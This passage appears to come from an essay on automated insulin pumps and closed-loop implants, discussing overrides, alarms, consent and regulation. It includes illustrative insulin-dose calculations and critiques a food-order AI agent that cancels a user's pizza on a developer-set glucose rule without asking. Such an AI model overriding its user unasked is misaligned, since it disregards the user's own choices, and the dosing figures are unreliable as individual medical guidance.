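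ADCES tells 780G users not to enter fake carbohydrates, because this increases the risk of lows and makes glucose more variable. But *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that researchers in CRISTAL, a trial of the same pump in pregnancy, advised participants to enter more carbohydrate than they were eating. The advice had some justification, because the pump's lowest target, 100 mg/dL, may be too high for pregnancy. The trial's protocol, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, also explains that when the pump predicts a raised risk of a low, it gives a smaller meal dose than the user's settings call for. A larger entry partly cancels that reduction. Time in range improved overnight but not over the whole day, so the trial only weakly supports entering extra carbohydrate, even under medical supervision.

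Some systems let users request more insulin without entering fake carbohydrates, so the software's record of meals stays accurate. A Tandem user can switch to another stored profile, and many keep versions with 30%, 50% or 100% more insulin, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. Tandem recommends switching profiles over entering fake carbohydrates. The phone app CamAPS FX has a Boost setting, which raises the algorithm's estimate of the user's insulin needs by about 35%, and an Ease-off setting, which reduces insulin delivery.

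### Noticing that something is wrong

Pumps and sensors rely on alarms to get a person's attention. For *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a Californian health system about how often their devices sounded and what they did in response.

| | Automated delivery (515 people) | Pump and CGM in manual mode (79) | CGM only (244) |
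|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 49% | 35% | 32% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Often or always overcorrect lows | 34% | 33% | 26% |
| Often or always overcorrect highs | 17% | 13% | 20% |

Automation could well cause more alarms. The pump adds its own warnings about blockages, lost signals and changes of mode, and a single low glucose reading may set off the pump, a phone and a watch, which the user has to silence separately.

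The survey can't show that automation was the cause, though, because people answered it only once and were not randomly assigned to devices. People whose glucose is harder to control may be more likely to get an automated pump and also have more alarms. Everett and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and years with diabetes, but they had no glucose readings or alarm logs. Only 18% of those invited responded, and people fed up with alarms may have been more likely to respond.

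The danger of ignoring an alarm also depends on its cause. The wearer may be right to wait if the pump has already stopped insulin because of mildly low blood sugar, but only a person can fix blocked tubing. The survey didn't distinguish between kinds of alarm, so the 36% could include a lot of sensible behaviour.

In *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), the same team analysed written comments from 535 people who took the survey. One man complained that after he treats a low at night, the alarm sounds every five minutes until the reading recovers, which can take half an hour. Another works on a sound stage, where his phone can only vibrate, so he sometimes misses highs and lows. But a woman who used to wake every two hours to test her glucose wrote that her sensor's alarms finally let her sleep, so removing alarms to reduce the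 burden would leave her worse off.

### Understanding what is wrong

Another woman who took the survey was getting "urgently low" alerts but didn't feel low, and a finger-prick test showed 400 mg/dL. She wrote that treating the supposed low could easily have put her into ketoacidosis. Hers is a single short comment with no sensor record, so it can't show what went wrong or how often this happens. She also doesn't say whether a pump was using the readings. If one was, it would have been withholding insulin she badly needed.

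She got this right because she knew what a low feels like and had a meter to check. That knowledge may fade when software controls most of the insulin dosing. Nefs describes users who forget key tasks, get worse at counting carbohydrates or dread having to manage without the algorithm. Clinicians quoted in *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* worried that users would lose the skills they need to go back to injections. Some people may never learn those skills. In *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need*, staff on a closed-loop trial said that new users needed less help in the first months, which left fewer chances to teach them what to do when things go wrong.

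This evidence comes mostly from interviews, which can show that people worry about losing skills but not how much skill they lose. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same people's dosing decisions before they started using an automated pump and again some years later.

Some skills also matter less while the loop is working. Galeano and colleagues describe a crossover trial in which 34 adults spent 80.5% of the time in their target glucose range with simplified meal announcements and 77.7% with precise ones. They also had slightly less mild low glucose with the simplified announcements. If that result holds up, a user who can no longer count carbohydrates exactly has lost little until the pump breaks and they need to choose their own doses, perhaps for the first time in years.

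People can also trust the system too little. Nefs reports that in some studies of the first hybrid systems, up to a third of users stopped using the algorithm within three to six months, for reasons that included fear, supply problems and technical frustrations. Those who had tight glucose control before they started found it especially hard to let the algorithm take over. They tended to intervene when their glucose drifted, but the software needed to handle some of those drifts itself to adapt.

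### Being able to act

Sometimes people can't physically get to the device. Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026), in *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, interviewed five Norwegian users of the 780G insulin pump about exercise. One pointed out that a skier at −20°C can't dig the pump out from under layers of clothes to look at it. A watch display would help, but some participants couldn't get the readings onto another device even with a compatible phone.

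The 780G also stopped several participants from taking as much insulin as they wanted, for example for a meal after exercise, when the pump had suspended insulin because their glucose was low. They ate anyway, and their glucose went too high. One said they would willingly sign a document taking responsibility if the pump let them take the dose.

The interviews can't show that the participants would have chosen better doses than the pump, even though they were experienced and had fairly good glucose control. Hjortdahl and colleagues didn't compare glucose in automatic and manual mode, and people who volunteer to talk about exercise problems have probably had more of them than most.

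A request for insulin during a low also warrants suspicion, because the person may be confused, irritable or wrongly certain that they are fine. Clinicians treat glucose below 54 mg/dL as serious partly because it is likely to impair thinking. Someone at 50 mg/dL who requests 5 units may be about to eat a large dinner, or may be too muddled to realise that they have already taken the dose, and the pump cannot distinguish between the two.

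The person may not notice that their glucose is low, especially if they have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. None of the studies of overrides tested people's decisions while their glucose was low, so they don't show how often poor judgement leads to a harmful override.

For some older people, the difficulty lasts longer. Galeano and colleagues cite a study of 801 older adults in which severe lows were associated with roughly three times the risk of impaired cognition. The study looked at people at one point in time, so it is unclear whether the lows damaged their thinking or impaired thinking led to more dosing mistakes. Either way, people who struggle to manage a pump may be the ones who most need it to stop insulin automatically. In the AIDE-T1D trial, Control-IQ was safe in participants with mild cognitive impairment. People with more severe impairment rarely take part in such trials,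 and many depend on a carer to operate the pump.

### Having enough time

A wearer can cancel a watch's emergency call during its countdown, but overriding an insulin pump may take an hour or more to have much effect. Users of the 780G pump, for example, are supposed to set the exercise target one to two hours before they start exercising.

Suppose a person's usual target is 110 mg/dL, their basal rate is 1 unit an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50. To let glucose settle at 150 instead of 110, the pump has to give less insulin by:

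(150 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.8 units

Even if the pump stops completely, it takes 48 minutes to withhold 0.8 units of insulin, or 96 minutes if it only halves the flow. Meanwhile, the body is still absorbing the insulin the pump delivered earlier, and exercise makes the body more sensitive to it.

That works for a planned gym session, but not for someone who visits a friend by bicycle and, as one of the Norwegian participants put it, leaves when it suits them. Some participants took off the pump to exercise, which prevented low blood sugar but left them short of insulin, so their blood sugar was too high afterwards. Others ate without entering the food in the pump and also ended up with high blood sugar.

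Overriding the system in time can be just as hard when the change is slow. One participant moved from inactive work to a physical job, and the pump kept dosing for the old routine. Their glucose went low at least three or four times a day until they turned off automatic mode. The override worked, but they had already had many lows by the time they recognised the pattern.

Eating sugar raises glucose much faster than changing any pump setting. If 10 grams of carbohydrate needs one unit of insulin, then 20 grams offsets 2 units already under the skin. The pump would have to withhold all basal insulin for two hours to make the same difference. ADCES recommends only 5 to 10 grams for a mild low on an automated pump, instead of the traditional 15, because the pump has usually cut the insulin already and extra sugar can cause a large rebound, to which the pump may respond with more insulin. *The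 use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* notes that the Omnipod 5's algorithm cannot record that the sugar was a treatment for a low.

### When the override does the harm

People often override a pump because its limits stop it from giving enough insulin. During an illness or after a fatty meal, glucose may stay high while the algorithm is already dosing at its maximum. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that users then have to add correction boluses themselves, which risks overcorrecting.

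Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110. A full correction is (250 − 110) ÷ 50, or 2.8 units, and the pump automatically gives 60% of that, 1.68 units. Twenty minutes later the reading has hardly moved. The wearer loses patience and gives the full 2.8 units, ignoring the earlier dose. The total is now 4.48 units, and if they eat nothing and the pump does nothing more, glucose will fall to:

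250 − (4.48 × 50) = 26 mg/dL

The pump's bolus calculator accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses and would recommend only about 1.1 units, which is why ADCES advises users not to change the recommended dose without good reason.

*Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* calls this kind of stacking a common contributor to lows, especially among people who get alerts and watch their glucose change from minute to minute. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that automated closed-loop systems can't make up for an excessive bolus after someone overestimates their carbohydrates.

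The best data on overrides come from Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), who analysed a year of records from 7,464 CamAPS FX users in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*. The typical user turned on Boost about four times a week, for about an hour each time. The median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 0% during Boost and 2.1% when neither Boost nor Ease-off was on.

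That finding is a bit less reassuring than it looks, because people started Boost at an average of 229 mg/dL, and someone that high is unlikely to go low within an hour almost whatever they do. The extra insulin keeps working after Boost ends, but the analysis counted any low after that as part of ordinary time. To find out whether Boost causes lows, researchers would need to follow glucose for several hours afterwards and compare it with glucose after similar highs that people left to the algorithm.

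Users spent 7.0% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL while Ease-off was reducing their insulin, but they typically turned it on at around 114 mg/dL, presumably because they were exercising or expected a low. The figure is therefore not evidence that giving less insulin causes lows.

Royston and colleagues also checked safety reports from the 15 countries where the app was available. They found one case of severe low blood sugar during Boost, which the user had started shortly after overcorrecting with a manual bolus, and one case of ketoacidosis during Ease-off, which they attributed to a failed infusion set. Users may not report every event, but this is some evidence that an override with built-in limits is fairly safe, and that the danger comes from combining it with an unlimited one, such as a manual bolus.

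Frequent manual dosing isn't necessarily harmful. *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop* found that people with well-controlled diabetes gave themselves more boluses than those with poorer control and spent more time in range. It found no link between bolus frequency and time spent low. Many of those boluses were presumably for meals, so the study provides little evidence about extra corrections. Stacking doses can cause severe lows, but it is uncertain how often this happens with current pumps.

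### Who should have the last word

When a person and a pump disagree, four questions help to settle which should prevail:

- Who has better information about what is happening now?
- How quickly would a mistake cause harm?
- Which mistake is easier to undo?
- Is the person awake and thinking clearly?

The answer can depend on whether the person requests more insulin or less, even for the same person at the same moment. A large bolus is harder to reverse than a short pause in insulin delivery, so a pump should accept almost any request for less insulin immediately, sound an alarm if a pause goes on too long, and apply stricter checks to requests for more.

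While an adult is asleep, the sensor is the only source of information, and the person can't object or eat sugar. The pump should therefore stop insulin for a low without waiting for a response, but only for a limited time, like the Veo's two hours. Adding insulin calls for more caution. Tandem's Sleep setting is a reasonable compromise. It adjusts basal insulin to aim for a narrow range of 112.5–120 mg/dL and turns off automatic correction boluses.

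An adult usually knows when they are about to cycle uphill for an hour, while the pump detects the exercise only when their glucose starts to fall. They should be able to reduce or stop insulin immediately, in a couple of taps and, if possible, without taking off their gloves. If they want more insulin than the pump recommends, it should show them how much is still acting and what it predicts will happen, then allow the extra dose up to a limit. That would give the frustrated 780G user most of what they asked for. (Whether a signature given in advance should count is a matter of consent.) The pump should keep its automatic stop on throughout, because exercise can quickly leave a clear-headed person confused.

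When a young child is at school, a parent may see her glucose on a phone, but a teacher can see whether she has eaten her lunch or is running around the playground. All five systems have apps that let others follow the readings, although not with every sensor. ADCES lists no such option for a Tandem pump with a FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus. Parents of young children intervene often. Among CamAPS FX users aged one to six, the typical child had Boost turned on about six times a week, more often than in any other age group.

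If the system allows remote control, a parent who is away should be able to request less insulin. Before the child gets extra insulin, an adult who is with her should confirm what she has eaten and whether anyone has already given her a dose. That adult should also be allowed to give her sugar without waiting for the parent to call back, so that a lost phone signal doesn't delay treatment. The pump's automatic stop should work whether or not anyone is watching.

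The hardest case is a person who feels well while the sensor reads low. How far to trust that feeling depends on how reliably they notice lows. Suppose 60% of a poor sensor's low readings are real, and the person notices 80% of real lows. Out of 100 low readings, they would feel well during 12 of the 60 real lows and all 40 false ones, so when they feel well, the chance that the low is real is 12 in 52, or 23%. For someone who misses 77% of real lows, like the people with impaired awareness in the earlier monitoring study, the chance is just over half.

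In the earlier example, pausing insulin was worthwhile whenever the chance of a real low was above 20%. For both people the chance is higher than that, so the pump should pause insulin even though they feel fine. But they are awake and can check their glucose with a finger-prick in about a minute. They should wash their hands first, since sugar on the skin can make the reading too high, and repeat the test if the result is surprising. If the meter shows that glucose isn't low, the person should be able to restart insulin at once. Otherwise, a faulty sensor could leave someone with a true glucose of 400 mg/dL without insulin for hours.

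## Consent to being acted upon

One of the Norwegian pump users offered to sign a document taking responsibility if the 780G would give them the dose they wanted. Anyone who turns on automated insulin delivery does roughly the opposite, agreeing in advance to let software change their insulin when they might be asleep or busy, or might have changed their minds.

Advance consent fairly easily covers someone who is asleep and so has no opinion about the next dose, but it is much harder to apply to someone who is awake and pressing the stop button.

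### The argument for advance consent

The case for acting without asking has three premises:

1. While thinking clearly, the person chose a goal, such as avoiding low glucose at night, and agreed that the system should pursue it.
2. The action serves that goal.
3. Asking for permission each time would defeat the goal.

If all three conditions are true, the system may act without a new decision from the person. Ordinary medicine relies on much the same reasoning, since surgeons don't seek consent for each stitch. A pump that recalculates every five minutes does so 288 times a day, and approving every result would mean waking throughout the night.

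The first premise requires a reasonably free choice, which illness can make difficult. Some of the best evidence comes from people with deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions. An adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulator also records brain activity and adjusts the pulses automatically. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives* (2021), Outram, Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 21 patients in trials of adaptive stimulators, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to join. One patient said that after about 13 years of illness, anything was worth trying. That is a good reason to consent, but someone in that position may not ask many questions about the algorithm. Those who declined mostly had practical reasons, and few objected to the adaptive technology itself.

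### Means, surprises and changes of mind

Consent to a goal isn't consent to every means of reaching it. Someone who wants fewer episodes of low blood sugar hasn't agreed to let software phone their employer or cancel their dinner. The obvious solution is to ask for consent to particular actions, with limits. Most adults can understand and judge a permission such as "The pump may stop your insulin for up to two hours when the reading is low." They can't do the same with "The agent may act to protect your health," because it leaves the software to decide what it has permission to do. With narrow permissions, though, the system can't respond to a problem that nobody listed.

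Adaptive systems raise a further difficulty because their behaviour changes after the person has agreed to them. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive stimulators, and 74% raised concerns about consent and patients' understanding. One said it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Another imagined a patient enjoying a family wedding. The stimulator misclassifies the good mood as hypomania, an abnormally elevated state, and changes the stimulation, after which the patient becomes depressed again.

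No patient can foresee everything a treatment will do, so consent shouldn't require it. It matters more that the person knows the worst the system can do. An Omnipod 5 user can't predict tonight's doses but can know that the automatic rate never goes above four times the usual one. The equivalent limit would be much harder to explain for a device that affects mood.

People can also try a system before committing to it. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients spent two weeks each on continuous and adaptive stimulation, and six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. They knew which mode they were using, so their reports of feeling better may partly reflect their expectations. But their choice to continue is stronger consent than a signature before surgery, because by then they knew what the device felt like.

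The Muñoz study also suggests letting the device announce what it is about to do and letting the patient override it. A pump that makes 288 decisions a day would have to announce only unusual actions, or users would soon ignore the announcements along with their other alarms.

Preferences change too. Someone who wanted very tight glucose control at 25 may care more about unbroken sleep at 40. The standard answer is that consent continues only while the person can withdraw it. This works well for most devices most of the time, although people sometimes leave them switched on out of habit. It doesn't work if the person told the system in advance to ignore later requests to stop.

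### Ulysses contracts

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The Roman philosopher Seneca described more ordinary examples in *On Anger*. People who couldn't hold their wine told their servants to take them away from parties, and people who lost their self-control when ill ordered others not to obey them until they recovered.

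Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract. Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, defines it as an agreement in which someone else promises to hold a person to her present intentions later, and to ignore her if she then tries to cancel the agreement. Bell, in *Thwarting the diseased will*, points out that this is odd because most advance instructions help carry out a person's future wishes, while a Ulysses contract is meant to thwart them.

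In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses tells them beforehand to keep him tied to the mast, but his more recent order, given while he is tied there, is to release him.

One argument for following a Ulysses contract over a later refusal is that the person was thinking more clearly when she signed it. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends this argument for people with severe mental illness that comes and goes, who have relapsed before and can describe how it happens. Competence comes in degrees, so someone may pass the usual test of competence when she refuses treatment and still be less competent than when she signed the contract.

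That argument is plausible, but taken alone it would justify too much. Most people think more clearly after breakfast than at midnight, and nobody concludes that their morning decisions should override what they want in the evening. Franklin-Hall's condition is stricter and, I think, better suited to the problem.

On one view, a person's earlier decision has authority only insofar as it expresses the values she still has better than her later words do. A woman who begs for insulin while confused by low glucose still doesn't want the seizure it could cause, so her earlier instruction has authority. If she has really changed her mind about what matters, the instruction no longer has that authority.

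Ulysses's shipmates could apply that condition easily because he had told them exactly what he would say, the danger had a known cause, and it would pass once the ship was out of earshot. Software can't inspect anyone's values and can only measure something that tends to accompany poor judgement, so a binding agreement makes most sense where the two are closely linked. Very low glucose meets this standard reasonably well, but ordinary appetite doesn't.

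### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means overruling someone for their own good, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that isn't fully the person's own, because they are confused or lack a crucial fact. Hard, or strong, paternalism overrules a competent and informed choice.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of soft paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he might fall but isn't certain to, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

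Critics have long called Ulysses contracts strong paternalism, since they can override a legally competent patient. *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) replies that these contracts are part of a person's own planning for the future, and that this can justify enforcing some of them. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) addresses the same hard case, a patient with an episodic disorder who is competent to refuse when the contract would be enforced.

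The appeal to planning is a reason to respect the earlier decision, but not to put it above a competent refusal, because people also revise their plans. If a device can't distinguish a revision from a lapse, the safer policy is to hold people to the earlier decision only when their judgement is probably impaired, and otherwise to warn them and accept the refusal.

### What people with brain implants report

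Automation might reduce a person's autonomy even when they agreed to it. Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop*, worry that a stimulator for psychiatric illness could take the person "out of the loop" in areas such as mood, where people normally seem to have some conscious control. Outram and colleagues quote a description of such a device as one that "autonomously determines what the patient may or may not feel". Insulin pumps largely avoid this problem because the body's release of insulin is not under conscious control.

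Goering and colleagues answer the worry with a relational view of agency. People remain agents when they act with support from others, such as family and clinicians, and a device might provide similar support.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the first 15 people to receive an implant that warned them of coming epileptic seizures and left the response to them. Four felt more confident or in control, and one of them said the device "became me". A fifth ignored it. The sixth, who had never really thought of herself as epileptic, said the constant beeping and red lights made her feel sick all the time and without control. She became depressed again. So even an implant that only gives warnings can harm a patient's sense of control.

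A sample of six can show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) reports interviews with 12 patients who had a stimulator that responds automatically to brain activity, and with their caregivers. The patients and caregivers generally didn't think the stimulator had changed the patients' personalities or how they saw themselves. All 12 patients came from one medical centre, but the interviews provide more direct evidence about automatic action than the seizure warnings do.

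In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease, 39 of whom had complete interviews. All received ordinary stimulators, which clinicians program. After surgery, patients wanted less control of the device, though the researchers had expected them to want more. Over the same period, patients' sense of control over their lives rose.

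| View expressed about controlling the stimulator | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants primary control | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Wants to share control | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| Wants no control | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

Patients whose sense of control over their lives rose more also tended to have a larger drop in their desire to control the device, though the correlation was weak (−0.31). Many said they trusted the clinical team and felt unqualified to choose settings. These patients were handing control to people they knew, so the result may not apply to an algorithm.

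For *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains*, Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in trials of adaptive stimulators. Eighteen described gains in autonomy, such as managing daily tasks or depending less on others, and none regretted the surgery. However, one felt dependent on the stimulation to manage anxiety, and another found that merely thinking about their hands switched it on. Some participants hadn't yet had the adaptive function when interviewed, so the gains came partly from stimulation in general.

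### Relief or dependence

Diabetes requires constant decisions about food, doses and exercise, and handing some of them to an automated system can leave a person freer to do other things. Bruttomesso and colleagues report that automated insulin delivery reduces diabetes distress, the emotional strain of managing the disease, in adults and children.

The opposing view is that the person exchanges one burden for another. They may lose the skills they need when the pump fails, and all-day glucose readings also show roughly when they ate, drank, exercised and slept. In the Muñoz study, 91% of the researchers raised concerns about data privacy, and one asked whether a patient's brain recordings could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

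Both views can be true of the same person, and much depends on how easily they can stop using the device. A pump wearer can go back to injections for a while, and Bruttomesso and colleagues advise clinicians to help people take these "pump breaks" safely. Stopping is much harder with a device inside the skull, because a surgeon has to agree to remove it. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes patients who felt powerless or felt they were becoming a "machine", and lists the patient's own wish among the reasons for removing an implant.

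People who build their own insulin systems automate their treatment to gain control over it, which complicates the idea that automation means giving up control. Dana Lewis began her work because the alarms on her glucose monitor weren't loud enough to wake her. OpenAPS grew out of that work, and its users adopted the slogan "We Are Not Waiting", meaning they wouldn't wait for companies to sell what they needed. They automated more of their insulin delivery than any commercial pump then allowed.

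Their consent is unusually good in that they can choose the targets and limits, read the rules and change them, so agreeing to the goal is close to agreeing to the means. But they may not understand the code they can read, and someone who copies a friend's settings may know less about the worst case than an iLet user who has read the manual. This control also takes time and some technical confidence, which many people with diabetes don't have.

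### Insulin suspended during sleep

The case for advance consent is strongest when a pump automatically suspends insulin at night. The wearer chose to avoid low blood sugar, and suspending insulin serves that goal on average. An alarm could let the wearer decide, but they may sleep through it. Mill similarly argued that a person about to cross an unsafe bridge may be stopped if there is no time to warn them.

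Wearers in the Veo trial often seem to have objected to the pump stopping their insulin at night, since many of these stops ended within minutes. Some were probably right that the low glucose reading was false, while others may have been too confused to judge.

A wearer could settle this in advance with a small Ulysses contract, for example by setting the pump to require a finger-prick test before it restarts insulin after a very low reading. This requirement would pass Franklin-Hall's test, because hardly anyone's lasting values would favour risking a seizure. It would also let a clear-headed person with a faulty sensor show that the reading was wrong. A contract that gave the wearer no way to restart insulin until morning would be dangerous, even if they had willingly agreed to it.

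### A pizza cancelled at 185 mg/dL

When the user asks the food-order agent to deal with a pizza, as in the earlier tutorial, the request itself gives consent. Consent is harder to establish when the agent cancels the order because of a high biometric reading and nobody has asked it to do anything.

The argument for advance consent fails at almost every step when an agent cancels a pizza order because the user's glucose reads 185 mg/dL. The developer wrote the 180 mg/dL rule into the agent's instructions, so the user may never have chosen it. Cancelling the meal may not serve the user's health either, if they have already taken insulin for it. The agent could ask first without defeating the goal, because a person who ordered dinner a few minutes ago is awake and probably holding a phone, and the pizza is still in the oven. The reading is also barely above the usual target range, and a sensor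 that reads 10% too high would show 185 when the true value was 168.

Beck_Moulton defends the design by calling the agent "an externalized pre-frontal cortex" that helps people decide well when their biology is working against them. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, helps people plan and restrain impulses. The comparison has some merit. People arrange their surroundings to support their self-control, for instance by not keeping biscuits in the house, and the epilepsy patient who said her implant "became me" shows that a device can come to feel like part of the person.

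But that implant gave her information and she made the decisions. A person's own prefrontal cortex can also weigh glucose against hunger, money, a friend's birthday and the fact that this is the first pizza in a month, while the agent has only one reading and an instruction that somebody else wrote. The appeal to biology is also unreliable, because the wish to resist the pizza comes from the same brain as the wish to eat it.

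The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a better way to put the claim in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires, so someone may want a pizza and also want not to act on that desire. If so, cancelling the order could help them do what they care about more. But a glucose sensor can't detect the second desire. Suppose cancelling a regretted order does 1 point of good, and cancelling a dinner the person really wanted does 3 points of harm. By the earlier rule for triggers, the agent should act only if the chance that the person would regret the meal is above 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 75%. A glucose reading of 185 provides almost no evidence about that chance.

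The better design is a rule the user writes, such as one that holds any late-night food order for ten minutes and then asks whether to send it. The user has time to reconsider and can still place the order.

### A parent changing a teenager's settings

Parents choose a six-year-old's insulin pump, her glucose target and who can see her readings. At fifteen she may still be living with those choices, never having made them herself. If competence comes in degrees, the case for keeping her parents' decision weakens each year as she becomes better able to decide.

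Some systems, such as AAPS, let parents send commands by text message as well as monitor readings. Suppose a father at work sees a reading of 190 mg/dL and remotely gives his daughter extra insulin, while she has decided not to treat the high reading because she is about to play football. His goal is reasonable and probably hers too. But she is awake, knows about the match and could have answered a message, so he has no good reason to act without asking.

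Bruttomesso and colleagues recommend that clinicians set treatment goals jointly with the person who has diabetes, and also consider the skills and preferences of any caregiver. For a teenager, this could include agreeing which changes a parent may make and when, and how the pump will notify her. She might let a parent reduce her insulin if her glucose is low and she doesn't reply, but insist on approving any extra dose herself. Since a severe low could leave her confused, intervening then is soft paternalism and is easy to justify. Overruling her considered choice about a mild high is harder to justify, and changing her insulin secretly is worse, because she can't allow for doses she doesn't know about.

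Surveillance also has a practical limit. One of the Parkinson's patients in the first Merner study didn't want "someone else having a remote telling me what to do". A teenager who feels the same way can take off the sensor, which leaves her parents with no readings.

### A defibrillator at the end of life

A dying patient may want doctors to switch off an implanted defibrillator. The patient once consented to shocks without warning, because a person who is losing consciousness can't be asked first. The device still prevents sudden death as intended, but the patient no longer wants that and may prefer a sudden death to a slower one with painful shocks.

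If the patient is thinking clearly, their present wish should prevail. The original consent wasn't a Ulysses contract, because the patient didn't ask anyone to ignore a later refusal, and the refusal reflects a real change in circumstances. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016) treats informed refusal and informed consent as equally central for devices that act by themselves. Clinicians can turn off the shocks from outside the body and leave any pacing on. This leaves the next dangerous rhythm untreated but doesn't itself stop the heart.

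The case is harder once the patient can't decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that an advance directive records instructions for that situation, and gives the example of a person who calls herself a fighter and wants life-sustaining treatment to continue no matter what. If she wrote that ten years ago and is now severely demented and frightened by the shocks, her family has to decide how much weight to give the directive.

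Buccafurni's *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity* (2004) argues that such directives may not count. If a person's identity depends on psychological continuity, such as lasting memories and intentions, someone with advanced dementia may be a different person from the one who wrote the directive. Many people will find that hard to accept, but if it is right, it also undermines any consent the earlier person gave to a defibrillator. Leaving the device on then needs a separate justification, such as the good it still does the patient.

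An implanted defibrillator keeps working unless someone turns it off, and the patient can't do that from the bed. The practical danger is that nobody raises the question, so doctors should discuss when to turn it off while the patient can still answer, ideally before implanting it.

### When an insurer or employer sets the goal

So far the person, or someone who cares for them, has chosen the goal. Suppose instead that a health insurer offers a discount to customers who let an agent cancel high-carbohydrate orders. The software and the cancelled pizza could be the same as before, but the agent now serves the insurer's interest in lower costs. Cancelling those orders may both improve the customer's health and lower the insurer's costs for years, then stop doing both, and the customer might not notice the change.

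If the insurer lowered the threshold from 180 to 140 mg/dL, many healthy people would trigger the intervention, judging by the Framingham readings. Customers who agreed to the original threshold haven't agreed to the new one, and those who can't afford to lose the discount can't easily refuse it.

An employer's goal can conflict with an employee's. A haulage company might want its drivers' insulin pumps to aim for a glucose level of 150 mg/dL instead of 110, because low blood sugar while driving could kill someone. High glucose over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, so a policy that protects the company now would harm the driver's health in the long term.

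The company has a serious argument based on protecting other people, which requires neither paternalism nor the driver's consent. It justifies keeping someone off the road while their glucose is low, but not controlling their insulin, especially after the shift ends. The driver could meet the same concern by showing a safe reading before setting off and choosing a higher glucose target for the journey, without giving the employer access to the pump or to a record of every meal.

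## Regulation and responsibility for harm

In both the United States and the European Union, the rules for a product that uses glucose readings depend mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software that only charts a reading of 185 mg/dL may need no review before sale, while software that gives insulin in response to the same reading needs clinical evidence. If that insulin injures someone, a court may have to decide who was at fault, even if every company followed the regulator's rules.

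### From a chart to a dose

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. (For recalls, class I is the most serious.) Most class II devices need clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many also have to meet "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device.

The categories for glucose software roughly follow the order of the five degrees of automation. *Continuous glucose monitor data management system*, in the online federal code (eCFR), defines the lowest category. *21 CFR 862.1350* and *21 CFR 862.1358*, reproduced by the software firm Innolitics, give the rules for the next two.

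| What the software does | FDA category | Class and review |
|---|---|---|
| Organises past readings without recommending treatment | Data management system | Class I, no clearance |
| Repeats a sensor's alarm on another device | Secondary alarm | Class II, usually no clearance |
| Recommends a change in insulin | Insulin therapy adjustment device | Class II, clearance |
| Pauses or changes insulin by itself | Automated glycaemic controller | Class II, clearance |

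Software that acts on readings, called a controller, is in the same device class as software that only gives advice, but its special controls are much more demanding. Software that can only pause insulin, as the Veo did, also counts as a controller, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* database.

### What a sensor has to prove

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out 21 CFR 862.1355, the rule for glucose sensors that send readings to other devices. The agency wrote it after reviewing the Dexcom G6 in 2018. The maker has to compare the sensor with a laboratory method in a study of adults and show that enough readings are close to the true value.

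| Sensor reading | Share that must be fairly close | Share that must not be far out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70–180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

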